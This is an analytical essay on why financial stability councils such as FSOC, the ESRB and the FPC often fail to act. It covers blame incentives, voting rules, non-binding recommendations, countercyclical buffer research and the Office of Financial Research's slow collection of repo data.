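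An agency plausibly faces more blame for acting than for failing to act. If it issues a rule, it is the clear target for complaints, while a crisis usually has many causes and several agencies that might have stopped it. Schammo cites work by IMF staff on arrangements in which a central bank and a supervisor share the task of preventing systemic risk. The incentive to act can weaken if neither is fully responsible when a crisis occurs.

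Success doesn't correct the imbalance, because the public sees a cost of 20 and no disaster in all 100 cases. In 95 of them, the loss would not have happened even without the measure, and in the other five, the measure prevents it.

Officials may also hope that another authority will take the unpopular decision for them. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) can impose higher capital buffers on banks than national authorities have chosen. Schammo accepts that this power offers protection when national authorities fail to act, but he doubts that it makes them more willing to act. An authority under pressure at home could leave the decision to the ECB and let it take the blame. He thinks this argument would be stronger if the ECB had the main responsibility for these decisions, but national authorities have it and would still have to answer for a crisis.

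The AIG case shows that shared blame cannot be the whole explanation. The thrift office was solely responsible for supervising Financial Products, and it still failed to look closely. After the crisis, Congress abolished the office and gave its duties to other regulators. The prospect of taking the blame alone does little to make an agency act if it doesn't see the danger coming.

### Putting the home agency first

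Most council members also run an agency with its own legal duties. The SEC, for example, must protect investors and keep securities markets fair, orderly and efficient. Kohn pointed out in 2014 that no agency on FSOC had an explicit objective to maintain financial stability, though the Federal Reserve came closest. An agency head who puts the agency's own mission first is therefore following the law. This becomes a problem when a measure would help the system as a whole but bring the agency more work, a fight with the firms it regulates, or a loss of independence.

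This conflict arose over money market funds. Kohn saw FSOC's need to make a formal recommendation as a sign of trouble, because it meant that discussion among the members had not persuaded the SEC to act. Current and former SEC commissioners then raised three objections, none of which addressed whether the funds were dangerous. They argued that the recommendation intruded on the SEC's independence, that only the SEC had the expertise and procedures to judge what was best for securities markets, and that its chair should not undermine a process that involved all the commissioners.

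Even an official who accepts both goals may neglect one of them. Keller draws on economic research suggesting that people with several tasks concentrate on the one that is easiest to measure. A supervisor can count inspections and failed firms, but there is no agreed way to measure financial stability. Supervisors also spend much of their time with the firms they oversee, which invariably complain about the cost of new measures.

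A larger council has more of these competing priorities to reconcile. *Financial Stability Committees and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) found that countries were more likely to use the countercyclical buffer when their councils had fewer agencies, and linked this to easier coordination. The ESRB's handbook also warns that more participants mean a greater risk of inaction, but says this is not an argument for a single institution, because more participants also bring more kinds of expertise.

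Members with two jobs are not always obstructive. Kohn said that the heads of Britain's two main financial regulators, who sit on the FPC, had embraced its goal of financial stability and helped shape its measures to suit their own work. He added that, by all reports, FSOC had also improved cooperation among American regulators. Members who know each other's work may find it easier to agree on a measure, even if each would rather another agency carried it out.

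### Consensus and votes

Most councils decide by majority. A joint report by the IMF, FSB and BIS explains that this avoids the paralysis that requiring unanimity could cause, but notes that authorities often seek consensus anyway, for example in Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom. They have good reasons to, since council members must keep working together and may have to carry out the decision themselves. But routinely seeking consensus can give a reluctant member much of the power of a veto.

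The FPC had never held a vote when Taylor spoke in 2019. The law requires the Bank of England's governor, as chair, to seek consensus wherever possible. But any member can call a vote at any time, and Taylor said that this possibility had "decisively shaped" the way members reached agreement on a few important occasions. Members also wanted to avoid public disagreement. A voting rule can matter even if nobody uses it, because a member who expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

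The threat of a vote is weaker when a measure needs more than a simple majority. FSOC, for example, needs seven of its ten votes, including the Treasury Secretary's, to designate a firm. To see how much this could matter, suppose each of ten members has a 70 percent chance of favoring a measure.

| Votes required | Chance of approval if members decide independently | Chance if all ten always agree |
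|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (six) | 85% | 70% |
| Seven | 65% | 70% |
| Seven, including the chair | 51% | 70% |
| All ten | 3% | 70% |

Members hold the same views in every row, but FSOC's rule reduces a likely approval to roughly even odds. This too is an illustration, because nobody knows the real probabilities and members don't decide independently. They read the same staff papers and listen to one another, and in the United States the president chooses most of them. If they all thought alike, the voting rule would make no difference. When their views are partly correlated, the results will usually fall between the two columns, so correlation makes a demanding rule easier to satisfy and a simple majority harder to reach.

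FSOC's members voted 9–1 to designate MetLife and unanimously for the 2026 proposal, which suggests that their views are correlated. But a chair might call a vote only after securing enough support, in which case the published votes leave out proposals that lacked it.

Agreement can also be a warning sign. Keller describes groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. Ten members who share a mistaken assumption will meet any voting threshold, or dismiss a real danger without anyone objecting.

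### A politician in the chair

Finance ministers chair the councils in France and Germany, as the Treasury Secretary does in the United States. Kohn saw this as a particular problem for measures that restrain a boom. The Secretary represents the administration, which will be very conscious of the two- and four-year election cycles. Tighter credit could hurt voters before the next election, while the crisis it prevents might have come under another government.

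The chair's reluctance matters most when the chair has a veto. Suppose the chair in the earlier example has a 40 percent chance of favoring the measure, while the other nine members remain at 70 percent and all decide independently. The council would still approve the measure about 80 percent of the time under a simple-majority rule, but only about 29 percent of the time under FSOC's rule.

The case for giving politicians a role is also democratic, because limits on credit help some people and hurt others, and voters can remove an elected government that makes the wrong choice. The IMF, FSB and BIS say that a finance ministry's involvement can give decisions political legitimacy and let a council discuss policies outside financial regulation. Some countries seek these benefits while limiting the risk of political delay. Britain's Treasury has a seat on the FPC but no vote, and Germany's central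 bank has veto powers on a council that the finance ministry chairs.

Research on the countercyclical buffer complicates Kohn's argument. Fourteen of the 58 countries that Edge and Liang studied used the buffer between 2015 and early 2019, according to Brookings' *Stronger financial stability governance leads to greater use of the countercyclical capital buffer*. Countries were substantially more likely to use it if the finance ministry or the council could set the buffer or formally recommend a level than if the bank regulator kept that authority. The researchers' explanation is that giving the job to a ministry or council creates new procedures and makes it clearer who must answer for the decision.

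This finding suggests that politicians are not always the most reluctant participants. A minister who must set the buffer and defend the choice in public may be more willing to act than a regulator for whom systemic risk is a secondary concern. The finding does not refute Kohn, who wanted an independent chair rather than a bank regulator in sole control.

### Bias or good judgment?

Rules that make action difficult also stop bad measures. If each of the ten independent members in the earlier example had a 30 percent chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful proposal, it would pass about 5 percent of the time under a simple majority and less than 1 percent of the time under FSOC's rule. But moving from a simple majority to FSOC's rule also cuts the good measure's chance of approval from 85 percent to 51 percent. Whether the protection justifies losing good measures depends on how often harmful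 proposals arise and how much damage they would do.

Some proposals could do harm. Kohn, who wanted a stronger FSOC, warned that the tools for identifying threats were immature and that excessive regulation could make credit more expensive and markets less liquid. According to the ESRB's *Flagship Report on Macro-prudential Policy in the Banking Sector* (2014), raising a warning threshold reduces false alarms but misses more crises.

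The ESRB's handbook nevertheless favors acting fairly early, because a delay that ends in a financial crisis generally does more harm than a premature measure. This is reasonable guidance for a dangerous credit boom, but it is less helpful when officials don't know whether the danger is real, because most of the harm from delay then depends on whether it is.

Schammo uses the economic theory of "real options" to explain when waiting makes sense. A company considering a new factory may gain by keeping the option to build it later, when it knows more about demand. The same reasoning can apply to a council if the situation is uncertain, the decision would be hard to reverse and the members can choose when to act. A measure can be hard to reverse because businesses may miss opportunities that never return, and a council that backs down may lose credibility.

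But waiting helps only if it produces useful information. More data may show whether a credit boom is dangerous, but officials can learn how well an untested tool works only by using it and observing the effects, perhaps by introducing it gradually. Waiting can also close off options, and a financial crisis is hard to reverse. Schammo cites the Bank of England researchers Saleem Bahaj and Angus Foulis, who argue that deep uncertainty may call for more action, to prepare for the worst case. But he also cites the economist Stijn Claessens, who advises modesty because so little is known. When experts disagree about what an unbiased official would do, an outsider will struggle to show that a particular official was biased.

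Keller points out that a crisis shows that policy has failed, but the absence of one does not show that policy has worked, because a crisis may still be coming. A crisis also does not prove that officials were biased, since they may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

Schammo takes policymakers' concerns about an inaction bias among national authorities "at face value" to assess the EU's response. He does not try to prove or disprove that the bias exists, and he notes that inaction is harder to observe than action. He also thinks that accounts in which officials automatically give in to the bias are overstated. Some officials believe strongly in their mission, and an independent central bank may want active financial policy because it makes monetary policy easier. Guided discretion, in which published indicators oblige officials to explain themselves, can also make inaction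 less comfortable.

Taylor offered another innocent explanation, that inaction often reflected the FPC's view of which risks mattered most. A committee that must deal with the dangers it warns about has to choose among them, whereas one that only issues warnings can list every conceivable danger. This fits the long lists of concerns in FSOC's annual reports. But Taylor was defending his own committee, and an official putting off a difficult decision could give the same explanation.

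Meeting records could help show whether bias explains a council's inaction. If members agreed that a measure was worthwhile and then dropped it because of an election or a dispute over which agency had authority, that would be good evidence of bias. So would a series of postponements in which members asked for more data, received it and asked again. Without such records, outsiders can see only that the council did not act.

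Brookings reports that countries with stronger councils were more likely to use the countercyclical buffer, and that this difference was larger when credit grew faster. This is consistent with weaker councils responding slowly to danger rather than facing less of it. But governments that already favored active policy may have created the stronger councils. The researchers also defined a council's strength partly by its power to act or direct other agencies, so the result cannot distinguish members who hesitate from members who lack the power to act.

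## How much does it matter that most councils can only recommend?

A council may agree on a measure but have no power to carry it out. According to Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability*, the member agencies in most countries control the tools for restraining a credit boom, so a council without tools of its own has to persuade them. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer*, found that most councils can neither direct an agency nor formally recommend that it act, and can only bring the agencies together to discuss the risks.

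If councils so often monitor risks without intervening because their powers are weak, councils with stronger powers should act more and recommendations should usually fail. Councils with stronger powers do seem to act more, but some recommendations have worked. The difference between councils may also partly reflect the kind of country that creates stronger ones.

### What happens when a regulator refuses

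The ESRB, the FPC and FSOC can all recommend action to a regulator. They differ in what they can do if it refuses.

The ESRB can warn an authority about a risk or recommend a remedy, but it cannot give orders to a national authority. Schammo explains that an authority that receives a recommendation must act on it or give "adequate justification for any inaction". If the ESRB judges that the authority has done neither, it informs the authority, the member states' ministers and, where relevant, the EU supervisor for that industry. The procedure ends there, and the authority faces no penalty.

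An act-or-explain duty therefore works mainly through embarrassment, but the ESRB can embarrass an authority in public only if a qualified majority of its General Board votes to publish the recommendation (Lombardi and Moschella, 2016, *The symbolic politics of delegation*). At the time of that paper, 28 of the board's 38 voting members were governors of national central banks. In some countries the central bank is also the authority responsible for systemic risk, so a governor may have to vote on whether to publish criticism of his or her own institution.

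Counting how many recommendations authorities follow would not measure the ESRB's influence. If it mainly recommends what authorities already plan to do, compliance will be high but the effect small. An authority can also be right to refuse, because credit cycles differ between member states and a remedy that suits one may not suit another.

The FPC can direct the UK's financial regulators to carry out a measure if the Treasury has delegated that type of measure to it and Parliament has approved. The approved types include extra capital against lending to particular sectors, minimum capital relative to a bank's total assets, and limits on mortgage lending. A regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practical, but the FPC cannot dictate the method or set a deadline. On other matters, the FPC can only recommend. The regulators must then comply or explain why they haven't, but the Treasury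 and the Bank of England don't have to do either.

The FPC has used both powers. In 2015 it directed the bank regulator to set minimum capital relative to total assets for the largest lenders. Its limit on high-multiple mortgages, which met so little resistance, was a recommendation it made in 2014. Persuasion is easier for the FPC than for most councils because the heads of both main regulators sit on it, and the bank regulator is part of the Bank of England.

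Before FSOC can formally recommend stricter rules on a risky activity, it must publish its proposal and invite comments. The recommendation goes to the agency with authority over the activity, and if there is none, FSOC can ask Congress to legislate. FSOC has used this procedure with an agency only once, over money market funds. It also makes informal recommendations, and regulators adopted one of these, on capital requirements for the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress has acted on none of FSOC's recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service, although FSOC urged it in several annual reports to reform the same two companies.

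### How a recommendation led to new rules

A money market fund buys short-term debt and lets investors withdraw their money on demand. Other mutual funds must price their shares at what their assets are worth, but SEC rules allowed money market funds to keep their share price at $1.00. This gives investors a reason to run if the assets lose value, because those who leave first receive a full dollar and those who stay bear the loss. The funds also had little capacity to absorb losses, and investors ran after Lehman defaulted in 2008.

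SEC staff spent two and a half years working on structural reforms to money market funds. One option would have held back 3 percent of an investor's account for a time after a withdrawal, so that people who left early could still share in a loss. On August 22, 2012, SEC chair Mary Schapiro announced that the plan had failed before the public had seen it. Three of the five commissioners would not support it, she said in her *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012). She added that it was now time for "other policy makers" to address the risk, according to JD Supra's *SEC Abandons Money Market Fund Reform*.

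The three commissioners did not all have the same objection. Luis Aguilar pointed out that money market funds were one part of a large cash-management industry, much of which escaped regulation. He questioned the effect of reforming that part alone and wanted the SEC to consult on broader questions first (Jim Hamilton's blog, *Commissioner Aguilar Responds to Chairman's Statement on Money Market Fund Reform*, 2012). In a joint response, Troy Paredes and Daniel Gallagher said they had considered the changes carefully, thought the case for them unproven, and were "dismayed" by Schapiro's statement (Jim Hamilton's blog, *Commissioners Paredes and Gallagher Issue Joint Statement on Money Fund Reform*, 2012).

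In September the Systemic Risk Council (2012), a private group led by Sheila Bair, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, complained that the three commissioners had refused even to let the public comment on a proposal. It urged FSOC and its members to use their "individual and collective authorities" before another run. On November 13 FSOC published proposed recommendations for reform. The SEC's own chair had reportedly asked it to, because a majority of her commission would not vote for reform. The SEC later adopted new rules.

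Schapiro had one of five votes at the SEC, but she alone decided how the SEC voted at FSOC. That gave her a second forum, and FSOC's proposal made her colleagues' refusal to act harder to defend because fellow regulators had publicly asked them to address the risk.

This was a success for a nonbinding power, but an unusual one. FSOC had an ally at the head of the agency it was trying to influence, which a council facing a united and unwilling regulator would not have. FSOC could also have tried to use a stronger power, designating individual funds or their managers, so the commissioners may have read the recommendation partly as a threat. The rules followed the recommendation, but that does not prove the recommendation produced them, because further analysis or a different proposal may have changed votes at the SEC. The rules also did not end the problem, and some of FSOC's members have taken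 it up again since 2020.

### Do councils with stronger powers act more?

The best evidence comes from the countercyclical buffer. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, grouped the 47 councils in their 58 countries by whether each had a basis in legislation, a designated chair, a voting process, and either its own tools or an act-or-explain power. Only 13 qualified as strong. Edge and Liang then estimated how likely each type of country was to set the buffer above zero, controlling for credit growth and economic conditions.

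Countries with the strongest councils were three times as likely to use the buffer as countries with the weakest. Of the 47 councils, 29 had four or more member agencies. Countries with these larger councils were less likely to use the buffer than even countries that left system-wide policy to a single agency.

The gap between bank regulators and other bodies was just as wide. The buffer had about a 45 to 50 percent chance of being used where the council or finance ministry set it, or where the council formally advised on it, and about a third of that chance where an existing bank regulator set it. This is encouraging for councils that can only recommend, because formal advice on a specific tool was associated with roughly as much action as direct control. One reason may be that authorities must review the buffer regularly, so a council that advises on it has to take a position each time,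 whereas a council with a general right to make recommendations can stay silent for years.

Strong councils showed no such advantage with another safeguard, the extra capital that regulators require from systemically important banks. Edge and Liang suggest this is because officials have less discretion over this capital. International standards largely prescribe the amount, and bank regulators set it through their usual rulemaking. A council has more influence over a new tool that requires repeated judgment.

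In the published version of the study, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), countries were again more likely to raise the buffer if their councils had tools and voting processes. Fast credit growth also made an increase more likely. The credit gap, the indicator that international guidance recommends, had no significant effect.

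None of this shows that the stronger powers were the cause, because governments that already favored active policy may have created the stronger councils. That alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose that a council's powers have no effect, and that governments that favor active policy use the buffer 50 percent of the time while others use it 10 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the countries with strong councils have governments that favor active policy, compared with 10 percent of the countries with weak ones, the buffer would be in use in 42 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second, a threefold difference.

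Edge and Liang tried to rule out the most obvious version of this problem, that a severe banking crisis led a country both to create a strong council and to act early the next time. They measured severity by the government's cost of restructuring banks or by the peak share of bad loans. Differences between institutional arrangements remained after they controlled for severity. But public opinion or a tradition of active supervision can also make a country more willing to regulate, and these are much harder to measure.

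The study's estimates could also change with a few decisions, because only 14 countries had used the buffer. Its definition of a strong council combines tools with votes, a chair and a basis in law, so the comparison can't isolate how much the tools contribute. Edge and Liang take no position on whether the countries that acted were right to do so.

### Faster relief during the pandemic

*Interagency Coordination Bodies and the Speed of Prudential Policy Responses* (Brei and Gadanecz, 2025) compares how quickly countries with and without a council responded to COVID-19. It covers 100 measures that authorities in 56 countries took between January and October 2020 to help the financial system through the pandemic. Forty-three of the countries had a council. The paper counts the UK among the 13 without one, because the FPC is part of the central bank. It measures the number of days between a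 country's first pandemic restrictions and each type of financial measure, adjusting for national income, population density, hospital capacity, region and the strength of the government's wider response.

Sixty-five of the measures used tools designed for individual institutions, such as waivers of capital or liquidity requirements. Countries with councils took the first of these measures about 20 days sooner than countries without one. Brei and Gadanecz also estimated that a country with a council had a 44 percent chance of easing such a requirement within 100 days, compared with 27 percent for a country without one.

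The other 35 measures released capital buffers designed to protect the whole system, and councils made no reliable difference to their timing. Countries with councils made their first releases about 15 days later than countries without them, but three days sooner when the researchers included follow-up measures. The contrast may be because councils are most useful when a supervisor has to use its own tools for an unfamiliar purpose. Colleagues on a council can explain to a bank supervisor why preserving every bank's capital would restrict lending.

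The evidence on councils' powers is contradictory. Brei and Gadanecz conclude that councils speed up decisions only if they have enough power to decide and implement policy, and that weak councils may cause delay by adding a layer of discussion. But their estimates for tools aimed at individual institutions suggest the opposite.

| Council's powers | First measure, compared with no council | All measures, compared with no council |
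|---|---|---|
| Share information and discuss policy | 32 days sooner | 30 days sooner |
| Warn, recommend, designate or set requirements | 12 days sooner (not statistically significant) | 17 days sooner |

The estimates are too imprecise to show that weak councils are faster. They also group councils that can only issue warnings with councils that set capital requirements. In simple averages, countries whose councils had the strongest powers released buffers soonest, but that group includes only three releases. The study is therefore clearer evidence for having a council than for giving it power.

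Most of these measures also loosened the rules, which is politically much easier than tightening them. Banks welcomed the relief, everyone could see the danger, and officials risked little blame for acting quickly. A few measures, such as dividend freezes, did restrict banks, but the researchers did not analyze these separately. Their results suggest that councils help agencies coordinate in an emergency that everyone recognizes. The results provide little evidence about whether a council will impose costs on an industry during a boom, when inaction bias should be strongest. Brei and Gadanecz also did not examine whether faster relief led to better results for banks or the economy.

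A 2013 paper by Lim and colleagues is the closest study of how quickly authorities tighten policy. It covered 39 countries and found that authorities restrained credit booms sooner where the central bank had a strong role, either as sole authority or as chair of a council. Edge and Liang point out that the paper used institutions as they stood in 2011, before many of today's councils existed, and that most of its countries were emerging economies.

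### Why legislatures create weak councils

Lombardi and Moschella read the legislative debates that led to FSOC, the ESRB and the FPC to learn what politicians wanted from these bodies. They found some support for two standard explanations. Politicians may hand a task to specialists because it is technical and because voters would punish them for restraining a boom. They may also adopt an idea that experts have come to share, in this case that somebody should supervise the financial system as a whole.

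These explanations don't account for why politicians gave new responsibilities to financial officials just as public trust in those officials had collapsed. Lombardi and Moschella argue that the new bodies were also symbolic, a quick way to show voters that the government had corrected the mistakes behind the 2008 crisis. Mark Hoban, a British Treasury minister, promised in 2010, "Never again can someone ask who's in charge and get no answer." This motive differs from the familiar one of creating an agency to take the blame for unpopular decisions, because here politicians wanted credit for their own decision.

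A politician with this motive gets most of the benefit when the law passes and has little reason to fight for powers that the council might use years later. Still, Lombardi and Moschella accept that symbolism does not explain why some of the new bodies received more power than others, which they attribute to each jurisdiction's politics.

In the United States, the Treasury proposed in March 2008 that the Federal Reserve become a "market stability regulator". Congress then turned against the Federal Reserve over its emergency lending and the bonuses AIG paid employees after its rescue. By October 2009 the idea of a single powerful regulator had lost favor, and a council under the Treasury Secretary was easier to accept, though the Federal Reserve also gained new authority over large firms.

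An EU official who followed the negotiations told Lombardi and Moschella that legislators had not delegated "any binding powers at all" to the ESRB. Member states did not want to give up control, and EU law lets the Union act only where it can achieve more than they could, and only as far as necessary.

Britain came close to having a weak council too. In July 2009 the Labour government proposed a Council for Financial Stability, chaired by the finance minister, that would monitor risks and recommend action to others. Labour lost power the following year. The Conservatives had blamed the crisis on the regulatory system Labour had created, and their coalition had the votes in Parliament to replace it with little compromise. Because politicians mostly blamed the Financial Services Authority rather than the Bank of England, they were willing to put a powerful committee inside the Bank.

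Edge and Liang used their data on the buffer to test the symbolic explanation. If legislators create a council to solve a real problem, we would expect them to give it strong powers and the council to change policy, but a purely symbolic council needs neither strong powers nor any effect on policy. They concluded that legislators probably created the strongest councils to solve a real problem and most of the others for symbolic reasons.

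The second half of that conclusion goes too far. Legislators may have believed that the agencies already had enough power and only needed to talk to one another, in which case a weak council would have been a reasonable choice. Edge and Liang themselves found in earlier work that most councils were designed to improve communication and coordination. The legislative debates don't settle the matter, because politicians say in speeches what they want voters to hear.

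### Power and willingness

A measure that depends on a council's recommendation takes effect only if the council backs it and the regulator follows the recommendation. Suppose a council backs one worthwhile measure in five and regulators follow half of its recommendations, so that one in ten takes effect. Giving the council power to direct regulators would raise this to one in five, and so would making its members willing to back twice as many worthwhile measures. Doing both would raise it to two in five. The power to direct applies only to measures the council backs, so it would make no difference if members never backed any.

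FSOC has largely left its existing powers unused. It has made no designations since 2014 and has never used its emergency powers. More authority would not have changed this, and a lack of authority was not what prevented action after FSOC's 2022 warning about interest-rate risk.

Power and willingness can also affect each other. For example, the new procedures that come with responsibility for the buffer may make members more willing to act. But Schammo argues that the ECB's power to overrule national authorities that have done too little does not change willingness to act. The ECB can only tighten measures, and only those that EU law provides, which do not include caps on mortgages. When it steps in, the national authority keeps all its responsibilities.

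He contrasts this with the ordinary supervision of individual banks, where the ECB can take over supervision of a smaller bank if the national supervisor falls short. This gives a supervisor that wants to keep its role a reason to do the job well. A backstop power like this is more likely to motivate a reluctant agency because the agency loses something when another body uses it.

How often officials must decide may matter as much as the power they have. An authority responsible for the countercyclical buffer has to review it regularly, so leaving it at zero is a decision that officials can be asked to defend. FSOC's power to designate new firms has no such timetable, so its members have been able to leave it unused for more than a decade without voting to do so.

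## Why do councils make little use of their power to demand information?

FSOC can ask a firm for data long before it is ready to designate that firm. Through the OFR, it can require financial companies to submit reports, and the OFR's director can back a demand with a subpoena. Yet the OFR appears never to have issued one, and it took more than ten years to start collecting data on a $2.3 trillion lending market.

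### What the OFR can demand

FSOC has more power over private firms' data than over its own members' data. Under the U.S. Code's *Council authority*, FSOC may "request" information from a member agency. The agency is "authorized" to provide it, but this part of the law does not require it to. FSOC can, however, require a bank holding company or a non-bank financial company to submit regular reports, as long as it acts through the OFR and wants to find out whether the company or its market threatens financial stability.

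The OFR can also start a demand for information without a council vote. The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* lets the OFR's director require reports from any financial company after consulting FSOC. The demand then goes through several steps.

1. The OFR coordinates with the firm's regulators and must rely on data they already hold "whenever possible".
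2. If the data are missing, the OFR can write a rule that makes a whole class of firms report, or it can ask one firm for particular data.
3. If a firm refuses, the director can issue a subpoena. The U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office* first requires a written finding that the OFR needs the data for its work and has coordinated with the firm's main regulator.
4. If the firm ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt.

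If FSOC still can't tell whether an American non-bank is a threat, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company.

The duty to try existing data first is sensible because it saves firms from reporting the same trades twice. But it also means the OFR has to find out what data many other agencies hold, and on what terms they will share it, before it can ask a firm for anything.

### Has the OFR ever used its subpoena?

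The OFR has probably never used its power to demand information. Richard Berner, its director at the time, said in October 2016 that it had so far chosen a cooperative approach (Berner (2016), in *Remarks of Richard Berner at a conference on Big Data in Finance*). In April 2023 Senator Tim Scott, the senior Republican on the Banking Committee, told Ron Borzekowski, the nominee for director, that the OFR had not used the power since its creation. Borzekowski did not dispute this in his written answers (Borzekowski (2023), in *Questions for Dr. Ron Borzekowski*). Warren (2023), a Democrat on the committee, said that the OFR had "apparently never once" used it. American Banker's *Senior Democrat calls for reinvigoration of post-Dodd Frank research office* later reported the same.

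Senators from both parties therefore agreed on the fact, though they disagreed about whether it was a problem. But none of these statements is an official count, and none covers 2025 or 2026. A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, might have settled the matter for the early years. GAO began reviewing the OFR in January 2015 but faced long delays in getting access to officials and information. It ended the review without a report, citing those delays, whistleblower allegations and a separate investigation by Treasury's inspector general.

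### How a gap in repo data became a rule

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, one firm sells securities to another and promises to buy them back soon at a slightly higher price. It is in effect a short-term loan with the securities as collateral. In much of the market, a clearing house stands between the two firms or a custodian bank looks after the collateral, so regulators can get data from the intermediary. In the rest, called "non-centrally cleared bilateral repo", the two firms deal directly. Hedge funds borrow heavily in this segment.

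Regulators had reason to worry about this segment before the Office of Financial Research (OFR) existed. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, had repo deals with 75 firms, many of which reportedly did not know how much the fund owed in total. Regulators didn't have enough data either, as the OFR (2024) noted in its final rule on this kind of repo.

Berner promised FSOC in the spring of 2013 that the OFR would fill the gaps, according to a later OFR statement in Finadium's *OFR update on bilateral repo collection*. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2014 Annual Report* (2014), which the council's members approved on May 7 of that year, recommended that the OFR and the member agencies work together on repo data. That October, the OFR and the Federal Reserve launched a pilot, according to the Office of Financial Research's *OFR Teams with Fed to Fill Key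 Gap in Financial Data* (2014). The pilot was the first time the OFR had collected data directly from companies, more than four years after Congress created the office.

Dealers at nine bank holding companies voluntarily took part in the bilateral repo data pilot, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Lessons from the Bilateral Repo Data Collection Pilot* (2016). Their snapshots from early 2015 covered about half of the bilateral repo market. The pilot missed trades by the dealers' foreign subsidiaries and activity that had moved away from the largest dealers, and firms recorded their trades inconsistently (Office of Financial Research, *OFR's Role in Data Collection*, 2015).

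FSOC called for a permanent collection of repo data in 2016. In November 2017 the OFR told the council that it would start with repo that goes through a clearing house, partly because officials needed those data to calculate a new benchmark interest rate. The OFR issued the rule for cleared repo in February 2019 and left the most opaque segment until last. Repo rates jumped in September 2019, and in March 2020 a fall in Treasury prices spilled over into the repo market. Regulators could not see a substantial part of the activity in either episode.

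The OFR ran its second pilot in June 2022, again with nine dealers over three days (*Why Is So Much Repo Not Centrally Cleared?* (2023)). The dealers volunteered data on more than 70,000 transactions. The OFR proposed a rule in January 2023 and published the final version on May 6, 2024. The rule applies to dealers and other financial companies with more than $10 billion of this borrowing and related guarantees. The OFR expected about 40 firms to report at first, covering over 90 percent of the trading. The first group had 150 days from the date the rule took effect, until December 2, 2024, to comply (Office of Financial Research, *NCCBR Fact Sheet*). The OFR later moved the second group's deadline from April 1 to June 30, 2025 (Office of Financial Research 2025).

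| Starting point | Time until the first mandatory reports |
|---|---|
| Berner's promise to FSOC, spring 2013 | About 11½ years |
| FSOC's recommendation, May 2014 | 10 years and 7 months |
| Launch of the first pilot, October 2014 | 10 years and 2 months |
| FSOC's call for a permanent collection, 2016 | More than 8 years |
| Proposed rule, January 2023 | 1 year and 11 months |

The delay is most fairly measured from FSOC's recommendation, when the council formally asked for the work. More than four-fifths of the delay after that came before the OFR proposed a rule, so formal consultation was not the main cause. Some of the earlier time was useful, because the first pilot showed how much firms' records differed. But the second pilot came seven years after the first pilot's snapshots. When repo rates jumped in 2019, the OFR could apparently have collected data more quickly by requiring a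 few dozen firms to report their positions on a handful of dates.

Nobody knows whether earlier data would have changed what regulators did in 2019 or 2020, but the delay meant the OFR missed years when this segment was very large. By the time the OFR adopted its rule, the SEC had decided to move most repo backed by Treasury securities into clearing houses. The OFR expected this to shrink the segment from $2.3 trillion to between $300 billion and $600 billion, and the number of reporting firms from 40 to between 6 and 15. It argued that the remaining trades would still be worth watching because they would be riskier.

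### Why the OFR moved slowly

Firms and their allies in Congress objected to the OFR from the start. An industry research fund wanted it to reuse existing reports and focus only on systemic risk (A-Team Insight's *The OFR Should Leverage Existing Regulatory Reports and Focus on Systemic Risk*). Republican lawmakers called it "Orwellian" and a likely target for hackers (Finextra's *Republicans raise hacking fears over new Treasury financial data office*). Berner accepted that firms would be reluctant to share data unless they trusted the OFR to protect it.

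These objections explain little of the repo delay, at least on the public record. Most of the roughly 30 letters about the proposed rule supported it, and none complained about the $10 billion threshold. The OFR gave firms more time to comply, but that added months rather than years.

The OFR also had trouble getting data from other agencies. Congress had told it to evaluate the stress tests that estimate how banks would fare in a crisis, but Carrier Management (2013) reported that in December 2013 the OFR still lacked the Federal Reserve's data. The OFR's outside advisers had urged it that August to do "whatever it takes" to get the data. Berner planned to negotiate an agreement with the Federal Reserve but had not yet made a formal request, so the OFR's own hesitation was part of the problem. The OFR also could not subpoena the Federal Reserve, because its subpoena power applies only to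 financial companies.

Agencies can share data through written agreements, and by 2016 the OFR had dozens of them. Each takes time to negotiate, and the agency or firm supplying the data may limit who else can see the data. By law, agencies also need FSOC's permission to pass on what the OFR shares with them. Data from abroad are even harder to get because no common authority or legal framework covers both sides. These limits slow the work, but without them firms and foreign regulators would probably share even less.

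A director considering a subpoena also faces the incentives behind inaction bias. Berner said that a subpoena can damage an agency's reputation and lead to slow court proceedings. Politicians add to the pressure. In 2023 Senator Thom Tillis asked Borzekowski, the nominee for director, whether the OFR should use its subpoena power "in anything but the most extreme circumstances". Democrats wanted the OFR to use it more. Borzekowski answered by repeating the conditions in the law, which was a safe reply for a nominee who needed votes. The committee approved him 12 to 11, but his nomination then stalled in the full Senate.

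When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the OFR in November 2025, the office had been without a permanent director since 2022, and no director had ever served a full six-year term. Congress tried to make the office independent by funding it through fees on the largest banks instead of yearly appropriations, and by letting the director testify to Congress without clearing the text with anyone. But the president can remove the director without giving a reason, and the OFR's size has changed with the party in power. The Center for American Progress counted 214 employees at the end of 2016 and 107 in September 2020. By fiscal year 2024 the OFR had the equivalent of 162 full-time employees. The 2026 budget proposed 72 posts, down from 196. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have eliminated or defunded the office, but the final law left this out.

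The OFR lost half its staff in four years, which made a ten-year project hard to finish, and the biggest cuts fell in the long interval between the two repo pilots. But weak leadership and staff cuts are only part of the explanation. The OFR did not propose a rule in 2014 or 2015, when it was growing, and it adopted the final rule under an acting director, James Martin.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

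A council that wants to demand data will hear that it has no evidence of a problem, but it may never find any without the data. For example, the OFR warned in its 2021 annual report that nobody could see clearly what assets backed stablecoins, and in 2022 it reported that this still made it hard to judge how fragile they were. Warren and Reed (2023) wrote to ask whether the OFR had used its powers to find out in the meantime, and if not, what was stopping it.

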